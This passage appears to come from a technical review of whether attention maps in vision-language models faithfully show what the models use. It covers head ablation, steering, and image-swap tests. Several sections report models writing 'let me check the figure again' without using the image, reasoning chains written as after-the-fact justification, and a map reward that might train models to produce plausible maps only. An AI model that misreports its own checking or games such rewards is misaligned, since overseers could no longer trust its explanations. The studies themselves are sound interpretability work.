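The gains are weaker evidence than the absence of losses. RealWorldQA has 765 images, so a gain of 0.79 points is about six more correct answers. The researchers also chose the layers and heads by trying several options on VMCBench, which includes converted questions from RealWorldQA and MathVista, so some of the gain probably comes from picking the best option.

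### Which weights changed

The noise replaced only some of the heads. Within each layer, the researchers ranked heads by how much attention they gave to anything other than the image, and replaced a band of that ranking. The VMCBench scores with noise depend heavily on the band:

| Heads replaced in each chosen layer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.34 | 48.71 | 66.79 |
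| The 30% most focused on text | 70.35 | 46.78 | 47.26 |
| The next 30% | 74.76 | 49.87 | 67.80 |
| The 30% after that | 74.06 | 48.90 | 67.76 |
| The middle 60% | 73.86 | 50.70 | 66.29 |
| All | 70.98 | 47.05 | 30.14 |

The noise scores in the first table match those for the second band of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and those for the middle 60% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. So the Qwen result apparently comes from replacing the weights of 30% of the heads in each layer, while the 40% most focused on the image kept their own. Those 40% are the heads one would expect to matter most for an attention map.

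The effect of noise also depends on which layers receive it. Noise in layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B cut its VMCBench score from 48.71% to 36.34%, and noise in layers 2 to 13 cut it to 30.52%. Noise in layers 12 to 17 lowered the score only to 46.92%, and noise in layers 14 to 25 didn't lower it (49.48%).

It is also unclear which weights the noise replaced within a head. The appendix describes how the paper selects layers and heads but doesn't state which rows of the attention matrix the noise overwrote. Each row holds one token's weights on the tokens it can attend to. The visual tokens' rows control how patches mix with one another, while the usual attention map comes from the text tokens' rows.

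The other clues conflict. An encoder's map links patches to patches, so it fits the patch rows most naturally. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also still answered 91.69% of the TextVQA questions in VMCBench when noise replaced all heads in layers 1 to 27. It probably could not have read a sign if every text token in those layers had received a random mix of patches. But the paper attributes the losses in the first band to damage to the text representations, which suggests that text rows changed as well. The collapse of LLaVA-OneVision-7B also suggests this, because changes to patches in the last seven layers have few layers left in which to affect the answer.

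If only the patch rows changed, the experiment shows that the decoder can work without much of the mixing between patches, perhaps because the vision encoder has already mixed them. It would then provide little evidence about text-to-image maps, because the model still computed their weights as usual.

### What survival under noise means for a map

The worst case for attention maps is that the noise did replace the text rows. If the noise has a variance of one and goes in before the softmax, the largest of 576 weights will typically be only about 2%, so the head returns something close to an average of the whole image. This is much like the test with uniform weights on text models and supports a similar conclusion. If the model stays accurate, it didn't need those heads to attend to particular places, so a map drawn from their original weights highlights places that weren't necessary for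 its performance.

This doesn't show that the original weights had no effect, because another head may have supplied the same information. Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change. If noise made 46 of the 765 RealWorldQA answers correct and 40 others wrong, the score would rise by the same 0.79 points. Testing a map would require counting the changed answers, especially on questions where the map looked convincing.

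The same paper reports that attention involved the relevant objects more often when the answer was correct. It examined 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from POPE and counted two patches as linked if the attention weight between them, averaged over heads, was at least 0.1. Patches on the object in the question were part of 13.1% of the links for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones.

The paper calls this a misallocation of attention, but the links run between patches, so these figures don't measure how much attention the question or the answer gave to the object. Object size could explain part of the gap, since a large dog covers more patches, takes part in more links and is easier to recognise. If links on the object caused the correct answers, noise in the patch rows should also do some harm. It did no harm in the chosen heads, which suggests either that the important links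 are in other heads or that links on the object accompany easy questions without causing the correct answers.

### Heads that find the object

A few heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B locate objects well, even though the average over all heads is noisy. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads For Visual Grounding*, call them localisation heads. To find them, they ran 1,000 pairs of images and descriptions through each model and kept the heads that gave enough of their attention to the image, at least 24% on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each pair, they then marked the patches with above-average weight, grouped touching patches into clusters, and calculated the spatial entropy:

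H = -Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is cluster i's share of the marked patches. One cluster of 20 patches has an entropy of 0, and two clusters of 10 have an entropy of 0.69. They recorded the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each pair and ranked heads by how often they appeared on these lists.

Kang and colleagues ranked the heads without using the object's true location, so they could then use that location to check the ranking. The attention of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Boxes drawn from LLaVA-1.5-7B's localisation heads were correct for 86.5% of the descriptions in one RefCOCO test, close to the 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to give locations.

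The two best localisation heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are both in layer 14. Noise in layers 14 to 25 did no harm, but it apparently spared the 20% of heads in each layer that focused most on the image. Localisation heads have to give the image much of their attention, so they may have been among those spared, and the two results don't necessarily conflict. But Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* that nobody had checked what happens without the localisation heads.

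### Switching off 20 heads

Park and colleagues scored each head by how much attention it gave to the correct object while the model was writing the coordinates of a box around it:

score = average over examples and output tokens t of Σ_j A(t, j)

where j runs over the patches inside the correct box. If a head gives three such patches weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, its score for that token is 0.10. They call the heads with the highest scores visual retrieval heads. Five to ten examples were enough to find nearly the same top 20 as 200 examples.

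They compared eight scoring rules by switching off the 20 heads that each rule selected, about 2% of a model's heads, and measuring the loss of accuracy. Whether a rule summed the attention or checked only the most attended patch made little difference. Switching off heads selected by attention from the output tokens caused much larger losses than switching off those selected by attention from the prompt. Losses were also larger for retrieval heads than for localisation heads, so the localisation heads had the tidiest maps but weren't the ones that mattered most for accuracy.

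In one test, Park and colleagues found the relevant attention heads in one VLM, then switched off the heads at the same positions in another VLM built on the same language model. Accuracy at locating objects fell from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma-8B and from 85.8% to 5.8% in a LLaVA-NeXT model. The two VLMs have different vision encoders, which suggests that these heads belong largely to the shared language model.

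The same heads mattered for answering questions, although Park and colleagues had found them with a task about boxes. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Benchmark | All heads on | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (attributes) | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial457 (3D spatial reasoning) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| SpatialRGPT (spatial relations) | 50.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 |
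| CV-Bench (vision-centred questions) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| MMStar (mixed) | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Switching off the retrieval heads lowered scores by between 9.4 and 41.3 points across four VLMs and all seven benchmarks. The largest drop was on spatial questions, but this doesn't show that the heads compare positions, because a model that can't find the cup or the plate in an image will also fail to identify which is on the left.

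The models usually still wrote valid boxes but put them in the wrong place, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that switching off heads damages the model in general. In one example about a purple bicycle, the model answered "purple" with all its heads, but without the retrieval heads it said the bicycle wasn't clearly visible. It could still write fluently but seemed to have lost access to the object.

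In sample maps from Park and colleagues, the average over all heads highlighted the correct object, but the highlight mostly disappeared when they left the retrieval heads out of the average. A handful of heads can therefore produce the part of an average map that looks right. In other models, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise from the remaining heads can hide that part.

### Steering and masking

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) applied two tests to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image, which tests whether the model depends on them doing so. Steering forces the heads to attend to a chosen region, which tests whether doing so can push the answer in a particular direction.

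Both tests change a head's scores before the softmax. Masking subtracts a large number β from the score of every visual token. Steering towards a region changes the score z_ij, from reading token i to token j, as follows:

z_ij + β if j is in the region

z_ij - β if j is elsewhere in the image

Text tokens keep their scores. If a head puts 10% of its weight on the chosen photograph in a grid of four, 30% on the other three combined and 60% on the text, steering with β = 3 raises the chosen photograph's weight to about 77% and lowers the text's to 23%. Kadir and Sonntag used β = 10,000, the default in earlier work. Steering this strong gives all the weight to the chosen photograph and none to the text, so the head no longer attends to the question.

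To measure steering, they asked a multiple-choice question about the grid and compared two runs:

steerability = P(correct, steered to the correct photograph) - P(correct, steered to a wrong one)

If the probability of the correct answer is 0.7 in the first run and 0.4 in the second, the score is 0.3. The subtraction removes any damage that is the same in both directions.

To measure how necessary the heads were, they masked them on a picture that showed the answer and on one that didn't, then subtracted the fall in probability on the second picture from the fall on the first. Masking hardly changed the average probability on the unrelated pictures, so the score is nearly equal to the fall on the relevant ones.

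These tests can give different results. A model may have several routes from the image to the answer, so steering one of them may have little effect even though the model normally relies on it. Forcing all the attention of 100 heads onto one photograph may also change the answer, even if those heads normally contribute nothing to it.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

Kadir and Sonntag also varied how they searched for the heads. They showed the model strips of six comic panels or six photographs and ranked heads by their attention to the picture the question asked about. The question either gave the picture's position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck"). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer. Combining these options gave 12 searches, and they took the top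 100 of the model's 1,152 heads from each.

A search repeated on another half of the same data found 96 to 99 of the same 100 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads with different pictures, 55 with a different type of question, and 49 with a different source token. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the searches do find related heads, but reading the attention from a different token can change half of the heads identified as visual.

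Whether the model relied on the heads also depended on the choice of source token. In the clearest test, Kadir and Sonntag used 120 grids of four photographs, each with a question that only one of the photographs could answer. They hid either that photograph or another one from the selected heads, while all other heads could still see the whole grid. The table shows how much more the correct answer's probability fell when they hid the relevant photograph than when they hid another one. Greying out the photograph in the image itself, which hides it from every head, gave a difference of 0.716.

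| Question used in the search | Attention read from | Heads found with comics | Heads found with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Position | Question | 0.194 | 0.222 |
| Position | Answer | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Named object | Last token | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Named object | Question | 0.381 | 0.333 |
| Named object | Answer | 0.247 | 0.181 |

The best set accounted for 53% of the effect of greying out the photograph, and no set found from the last token accounted for more than 1%. Random sets had practically no effect.

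This disagrees somewhat with Park and colleagues, who found the most necessary heads by reading from the output. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model writing coordinates must keep track of a location as it writes, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The ranking also varies between models. In InternVL3.5-14B, heads found from the answer had a necessity score of 0.133, compared with 0.071 to 0.084 for those found from the question. In both studies, the source token matters and no single source is best everywhere.

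### Why one random set is not enough

A set of 100 heads can affect an answer simply because it contains 100 heads, or because it comes from influential layers. Kadir and Sonntag therefore compared each discovered set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the discovered set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With one random set, p can't be lower than 0.5, however large the difference. With 20 sets, the lowest possible p is 0.048, which is still too high after correcting for 12 searches. They therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two most promising searches, which combined a named object with attention from the question. Each discovered set had a higher necessity score than all 250 of its random sets.

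By contrast, no discovered set steered answers better than its random sets at the default strength. The most necessary set scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets scored from -0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could make almost any discovered set look excellent or useless.

This raises doubts about what steering "gaze heads" shows. According to Kadir and Sonntag, Gandikota and Bau (2026) found these heads from the last token's attention to comic panels, and the model's answers followed the steered panel 83.1% of the time. The comparison used one random set, and the language model judging the answers always had to choose a panel. When Kadir and Sonntag steered heads found in the same way on grids of photographs, the score was -0.003. This shows that the effect doesn't carry over automatically, though it isn't a failed replication because the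 task was different.

The result may also depend on the steering strength. In a small pilot with β = 3, the two sets of heads found from questions naming an object scored 0.869 and 0.789, while the random sets they were compared with averaged -0.103 and 0.204. Each comparison used only five random sets, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.17. Still, the large gaps suggest that extreme steering hides a real difference between the heads, possibly because it removes the text from a head's attention.

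Park and colleagues also used a single random set of 20 heads, but this is a smaller problem for masking. In Kadir and Sonntag's tests, necessity scores for the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so one draw would usually have been close to the average. Park and colleagues also report large losses in eleven models.

### Drawing a map from tested heads

These results are a practical reason to distrust attention maps averaged over all heads. The heads that attend most to the image contribute most to the average. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with the most attention from the last token to the image, the necessity score was -0.002. The brightest parts of an averaged map can therefore come largely from heads that aren't necessary for the answer.

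The last token may also be the wrong place to read the map from. When Kadir and Sonntag masked their most necessary heads only where the question and answer options were being processed, the score was 0.140, at least as high as when they masked them everywhere. Masking the same heads only at the last token gave a score of 0.000. In these heads, the useful information seems to pass from the image into the words of the question, a step that a map from the last token would not show. The last token presumably gets the information from those words.

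A map from heads that have passed a masking test, read from the tokens where masking matters, is therefore more likely to be faithful than an average map. But "necessary" here describes an average effect. With its most necessary set of 100 heads masked, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.88 in the single-picture test, down from 0.995. It could usually answer using other heads, which a map of the masked heads would leave out.

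Blocking a head's attention to the whole image also doesn't show that the patches with the most weight are the ones that matter. A head could put most of its weight on an attention sink and still pass on essential information from a patch with little weight. Blocking the heads' attention to one photograph in the grid is a better test, because it checks where the useful information comes from. For an ordinary photograph, one could block a head's attention to the patches it weights most, then to the same number of other patches, and compare how each affects the model's answer about that photograph.

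Even a head that passes this test may only locate the cup and the plate, while other parts of the model compare them.

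## Attention during step-by-step visual reasoning

Many current VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. The stacked attention network and MAC also worked in steps, but they passed vectors rather than sentences from one step to the next. By the time such a VLM answers, its decoder can attend to the image or to several hundred words about the image.

Suppose a VLM is asked what the woman to the left of the door is holding. It writes "The woman to the left of the door is holding a cup" and then answers "cup". While it writes the sentence, an attention head might put 30% of its weight on the cup's patches. When it answers, the same head might put 90% on the sentence and 1% on the image, with most of that 1% on a bare wall. An attention map from the answer token, scaled to its brightest patch, would highlight the wall, even though the answer depended on the cup in the image through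 the sentence.

### How attention to the image changes along the chain

There is good evidence that attention often shifts from the image to the model's own text during reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens on all four benchmarks it uses, then falls while attention to the model's text rises. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes a similar neglect of visual tokens in long reasoning chains.

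In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), however, the pattern varied with model size. Smaller models attended to the image intermittently while reasoning and then sharply while answering, whereas larger models divided their attention more evenly. A map from the answer token could therefore miss more of the evidence in one model than in another.

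Part of the fall occurs simply because the text gets longer. A head that spread its weight evenly over 576 visual tokens and 100 text tokens would give the image 85%. After another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the image would get 34%, even though the head still weighted every token equally. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) also points out that the total weight on the image doesn't distinguish attention to the relevant region from attention scattered over the whole picture.

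A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), measures both how much models attend to the image and how precisely they attend to the relevant objects. It compares the ordinary (Instruct) versions of Qwen3-VL with the versions trained to reason at length (Thinking), at two sizes and on two datasets. The Thinking versions attended more to the image, mainly during the reasoning, but less precisely to the relevant objects. Correct and incorrect answers differed consistently in the amount of attention but not in its precision. The study is small and needs repeating, but it suggests a problem with heat maps scaled to their own brightest patch, because this scaling hides the amount of attention.

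### Tracing the answer back through the text

One remedy is to follow the attention in two stages, from the answer to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the image. *Saliency-R1* does this by multiplying the weights and adding up the products over all reasoning tokens t:

traced weight(answer, region) = Σ_t A(answer, t) · A(t, region)

Here is a small example with two reasoning tokens:

| Reasoning token | Answer's weight on the token | Token's weight on the cup | Token's weight on the door |
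|---|---|---|---|
| "door" | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| "cup" | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The cup's traced weight is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.182, and the door's is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. The traced map highlights the cup even if the answer token's direct attention to the image is zero.

The method then multiplies each traced weight by what the region's vector adds to the score of the answer word. This is the contribution a_i (u · v_i) from the example of region A, summed over layers and heads, with negative values set to zero.

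The tracing is approximate because it multiplies weights from the same layer and head. Information that a reasoning token takes from the image in layer 10 can reach other tokens only from layer 11 onwards, so none travels along the path that the layer 10 product describes. The product is a reasonable approximation if a head attends to similar places in neighbouring layers, but it fails if one head attends to the image and a different one attends to the text. It also includes only one intermediate step, so it misses evidence that passes from one sentence to another before reaching the answer.

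The developers describe the tracing as heuristic and concede that maps based on gradients or on hiding image regions may be more faithful. They chose their method because it needs no extra passes through the model. Its good deletion scores came from tests such as image captioning, so they apply more to the single-token map than to the version traced through a reasoning chain.

### Does rewarding a good map make it faithful?

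*Saliency-R1* uses its saliency map in training, so it needs one that takes little compute. For 8,080 questions, the data include a box around the relevant region. The model writes eight responses to a question, and each can earn up to three points: one for a correct answer, one for the right format, and up to one for the share of the traced map inside the box. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If two responses are both correct and well formatted, but one has 50% of its map in the box and the other has 10%, they score 2.5 and 2.1.

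The brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box for 24.5% of test questions with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and for 38.6% after training. The same kind of training without the map reward reached 32.6%, so the reward accounts for less than half of the gain. Twelve volunteers rated the maps for ten questions, giving the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original's 3.6.

All of this measures plausibility, so if the model works out a bus's colour from the bus stop, a response with a faithful map scores lower than one whose map happens to cover the bus. The reward can therefore train the model either to use the bus or only to produce a map that covers it. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained attention weights on human maps. Here, however, the map is harder to change without also changing what the answer depends on.

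The developers did test dependence, by adding noise either to the foreground or to the background of the test images. Their column headings would have accuracy rise as the noise gets stronger, so the columns probably alternate between foreground and background. Read that way, the results are:

| Noise added to | Loss of accuracy, original model | Loss of accuracy, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, mild | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
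| Foreground, strong | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Background, mild | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Background, strong | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

The trained model seems to rely more on the foreground, but, contrary to the developers' summary, it doesn't rely less on the background. This is better evidence of grounding than the ratings are. However, the comparison is between the original model and the fully trained one, which had also learned from about 270,000 worked examples, so a version trained without the map reward might show the same change.

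Training on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, gave an average accuracy only 0.6% below the full method's. This may mean that attending to the right regions improves accuracy. But HINT also raised accuracy, and Shrestha and colleagues got the same gain with irrelevant regions. The obvious control is to reward maps that fall inside randomly placed boxes.

### Swapping the image while the model "looks again"

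Reasoning chains often contain sentences such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the model then uses the image, with a method they call VisualSwap:

1. The model reasons about image A and reaches an answer.
2. The researchers add a sentence to its response that promises another check of the figure for mistakes.
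3. They replace image A with image B, which looks similar but has a different correct answer.
4. The model continues from that sentence.

In one pair, an angle in a geometry diagram changes from 60° to 50°. A model that processed the image again would detect the change and correct its calculation.

The researchers replace image A with image B and run the whole context through the model again. This recomputes all the hidden states, including those of the old reasoning tokens, so only the text is left over from image A.

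The 800 image pairs come from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions, 200 from each. Annotators made the alternative images with an image generator and kept the resolution the same so that the number of visual tokens wouldn't change. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the important difference every time.

Shi and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE families. All of them lost accuracy, and those trained to reason at length usually lost the most. In a second version of the test, the model finishes its response before the swap, and a user then asks it to check the image again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four models that took both versions.

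| Model | Ordinary question | Swap while the model "checks" | Swap, then a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest model's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1% and recovered to 85.4% when a user asked. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which of the two images the 88.8% belongs to. The figure for the other image is 84.4%, so the fall is at least 50 points either way.) Since accuracy recovered, the fall can't be because the model is unable to read image B or process so much text.

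The model mostly stuck to its earlier reasoning. Of the 80 questions it got wrong both before and after the swap, it repeated the same mistake on 72. Keeping more of the earlier reasoning also lowered accuracy, which on the geometry questions from MathVerse fell from 96.5% with none of it to 58.5% with the first quarter and 22.5% with all of it.

Two further checks make it unlikely that the setup caused the failure. When the researchers swapped the image at a point where the 235B Thinking model had written such a sentence on its own, accuracy was 35.3%, almost the same as when they had added the sentence themselves. When they swapped in an unrelated picture, the model detected the swap in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% after a user's request.

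The first answer may still have used image A. A person who has taken careful notes on a diagram may also work from the notes, and in ordinary use the image doesn't change. But the test does show that the sentence "let me check the figure again" is poor evidence that the model checked it. If the answer stays the same whatever the image contains, a heat map taken at that sentence would be poor evidence too.

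### What the attention measurements explain

Shi and colleagues explain the failure by a lack of attention to the image. In 100 cases, they averaged the total attention to visual tokens over the 100 tokens before and the 100 tokens after the instruction to check. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking:

| Layer | Model's own check: before | After | User's request: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
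| 54 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

They emphasize that attention increases about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own sentence. But much of that difference comes from a lower starting point before the user's request. The levels afterwards are fairly close, and practically the same in layer 57, while accuracy is 34.1% in one case and 85.4% in the other. The model's own sentence also raised attention by about half to four-fifths, so its effect is hard to call negligible. The total amount of attention in these layers therefore can't fully explain the gap in accuracy. The gap may depend on where the attention went, which heads were involved, or what later layers did with the result, but the scores don't measure any of these.

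An intervention gives better evidence that the amount of attention to the image matters to some extent. Doubling the attention weights on the image while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking continued its response raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 67.5% it reached after a user's request. If the weights still had to add up to one, doubling those on the image also reduced those on the old text, which could have caused some of the gain.

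### When the answer follows the written relation

The questions in VisualSwap mostly require calculation. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the eye-movement study) reports a closely related test of spatial relations. Zhang showed a model two overlapping shapes, and the model wrote its reasoning about which was in front. Zhang then removed the concluding sentence, kept the rest of the reasoning fixed, and replaced the image with a matching one in which the other shape was in front. The image effect is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and zero if the answer never changes with the image.

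The effect ranged from 3.0 to 76.5 points when seven open models answered directly, and from 2.0 to 8.9 points when their own reasoning was held fixed. On photographs that Zhang mirrored to swap left and right, the average effect fell from 69.6 to 3.4 points. So once the reasoning contains a sentence such as "the cup is left of the plate", the answer comes almost entirely from that sentence.

Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which the models were right when they answered directly and wrong when they reasoned first. In 57% of them, the last relation stated in the reasoning was false. In another 24%, it was true, but the model then picked the wrong option. An attention map from the answer token can't reveal either error, because the first happened before that token and the second happened in the text.

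Six closed models behaved less uniformly. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image when it contradicted their own correct sentence. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with their reasoning mode off, followed the text. At least two of the first three reasoned again before answering, which may be why they followed the image. The findings about open models therefore don't apply to every current system.

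### Missing the region, or misdescribing it

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, used pairs of pictures to study the text itself. Their 3,000 pairs differ in the colour or position of an object, or because an object is missing, and the model has to describe the differences. It can't easily guess them from what is common in photographs. From the attention maps of such cases, they distinguish two failures:

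- **Perceptual blindness.** The map shows hardly any attention on the region that differs, and the model seems to guess.
- **Perception-reasoning dissociation.** The map highlights the correct region, but the text gives it a wrong attribute, for example by calling a blue cup green.

They regard the second failure as rationalisation after the fact, in which a plausible story overrides what the model attended to. An attention map can't establish this. The model may have read the cup's patches but got the colour wrong, which would make the map faithful and the error one of perception. Or the word "green" may have come from the surrounding text. Repainting the cup would help distinguish these explanations, because the stated colour should tend to change with the paint only if the model read the patches.

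The benchmark scores don't settle this either. GLM-4.5V noticed a difference in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but its score for faithful reasoning was 58.3%. Lv and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models see more than they report accurately. However, noticing one difference is much easier than describing up to five, so even a model that reported everything it saw would show a gap.

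They also asked the models, in separate questions, whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. As the differences got harder to see, GPT-4o's rate of contradictory answers rose from 5.0% to 22.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, perhaps because a model that misses a small change will consistently answer that the pictures match. Consistent answers therefore don't guarantee that the model looked in the right place.

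### Checking whether each step is true

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check the steps of a chain without using attention. They divide the chain into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Another VLM judges whether each perception step is true of the image. The unfaithful perception rate is

false perception sentences / all perception sentences

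If a reasoning chain contains "the woman is left of the door", "she is holding a phone" and "so the answer is phone", the first two are perception steps. If she is actually holding a cup, one of those two steps is wrong, so the rate is 50%.

The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with human annotators on which steps were perception and 0.69 on which were true. The average rate is therefore more reliable than the judge's label for any single sentence.

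ThinkLite-VL, a 7B reasoning model, got 65% of its answers wrong on MMVP, a benchmark of perception questions. In its reasoning, 8.4% of the perception sentences were false. Uppaal and colleagues then used another model to find false steps and had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the share of false perception sentences fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. Making the steps more accurate doesn't reliably improve the answers, which is a reason to doubt that the answers always depend on them.

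Uppaal and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful if it is true of the image, but a model can write a true sentence such as "the bus is red" from its prior expectations about the answer alone. They acknowledge that a model can also go straight from its internal state to an answer and write the reasoning chain as a justification.

### How to test a single step

A separate map for each sentence can show where the chosen heads attended while the model wrote it. For the question about the woman, maps that move from the door to the woman to the cup fit the written steps and are more informative than a single map of the wall. But they don't establish that the cup's patches determined the word "cup", or that this word determined the answer. Testing these two links requires separate interventions.

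One would first replace the cup in the picture with a phone, keep the text up to the sentence about what she is holding, and have the model write that sentence again. Next, one would keep the original sentence and change only the picture. Finally, one would keep the picture and change "cup" to "phone" in the text. The results should separate cases that can all produce the same maps:

| What the model does | New picture, sentence written again | New picture, old sentence | Old picture, edited sentence |
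|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the cup, then answers from the sentence | Sentence changes | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Reads the cup, then answers from the image | Sentence changes | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Guesses the sentence, then answers from it | Sentence stays | Answer stays | Answer changes |

Zhang's fixed-reasoning test corresponds to the second column. Zhang also tried the third kind of change by correcting the first relation a model had written. In five of six models, this raised accuracy 14.3 to 34.9 points above that of direct answers, so the written relation affected the result.

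These tests show whether the step used the cup. To test the map as well, one could apply the blocking test for single heads to the tokens of that sentence. The test would compare how often the sentence changes when those tokens can't attend to the brightest patches with how often it changes when they can't attend to other patches. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a similar block that starts at a chosen token and leaves earlier computation unchanged, but it blocks the whole image.

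If earlier states are left in place, any tokens that have already copied the blocked content can still pass it on, as *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains for the words of a question. If the model still writes the sentence after the block, it may have taken the cup from an earlier token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that blocking a path shows what the model loses without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. Its alternative is to copy in internal states from a run with a different image. For this question, that means copying the states of the brightest patches from the run with the phone, again with other patches as a control. If "cup" then becomes "phone" far more often than in the control, the map has identified a region that this step used.
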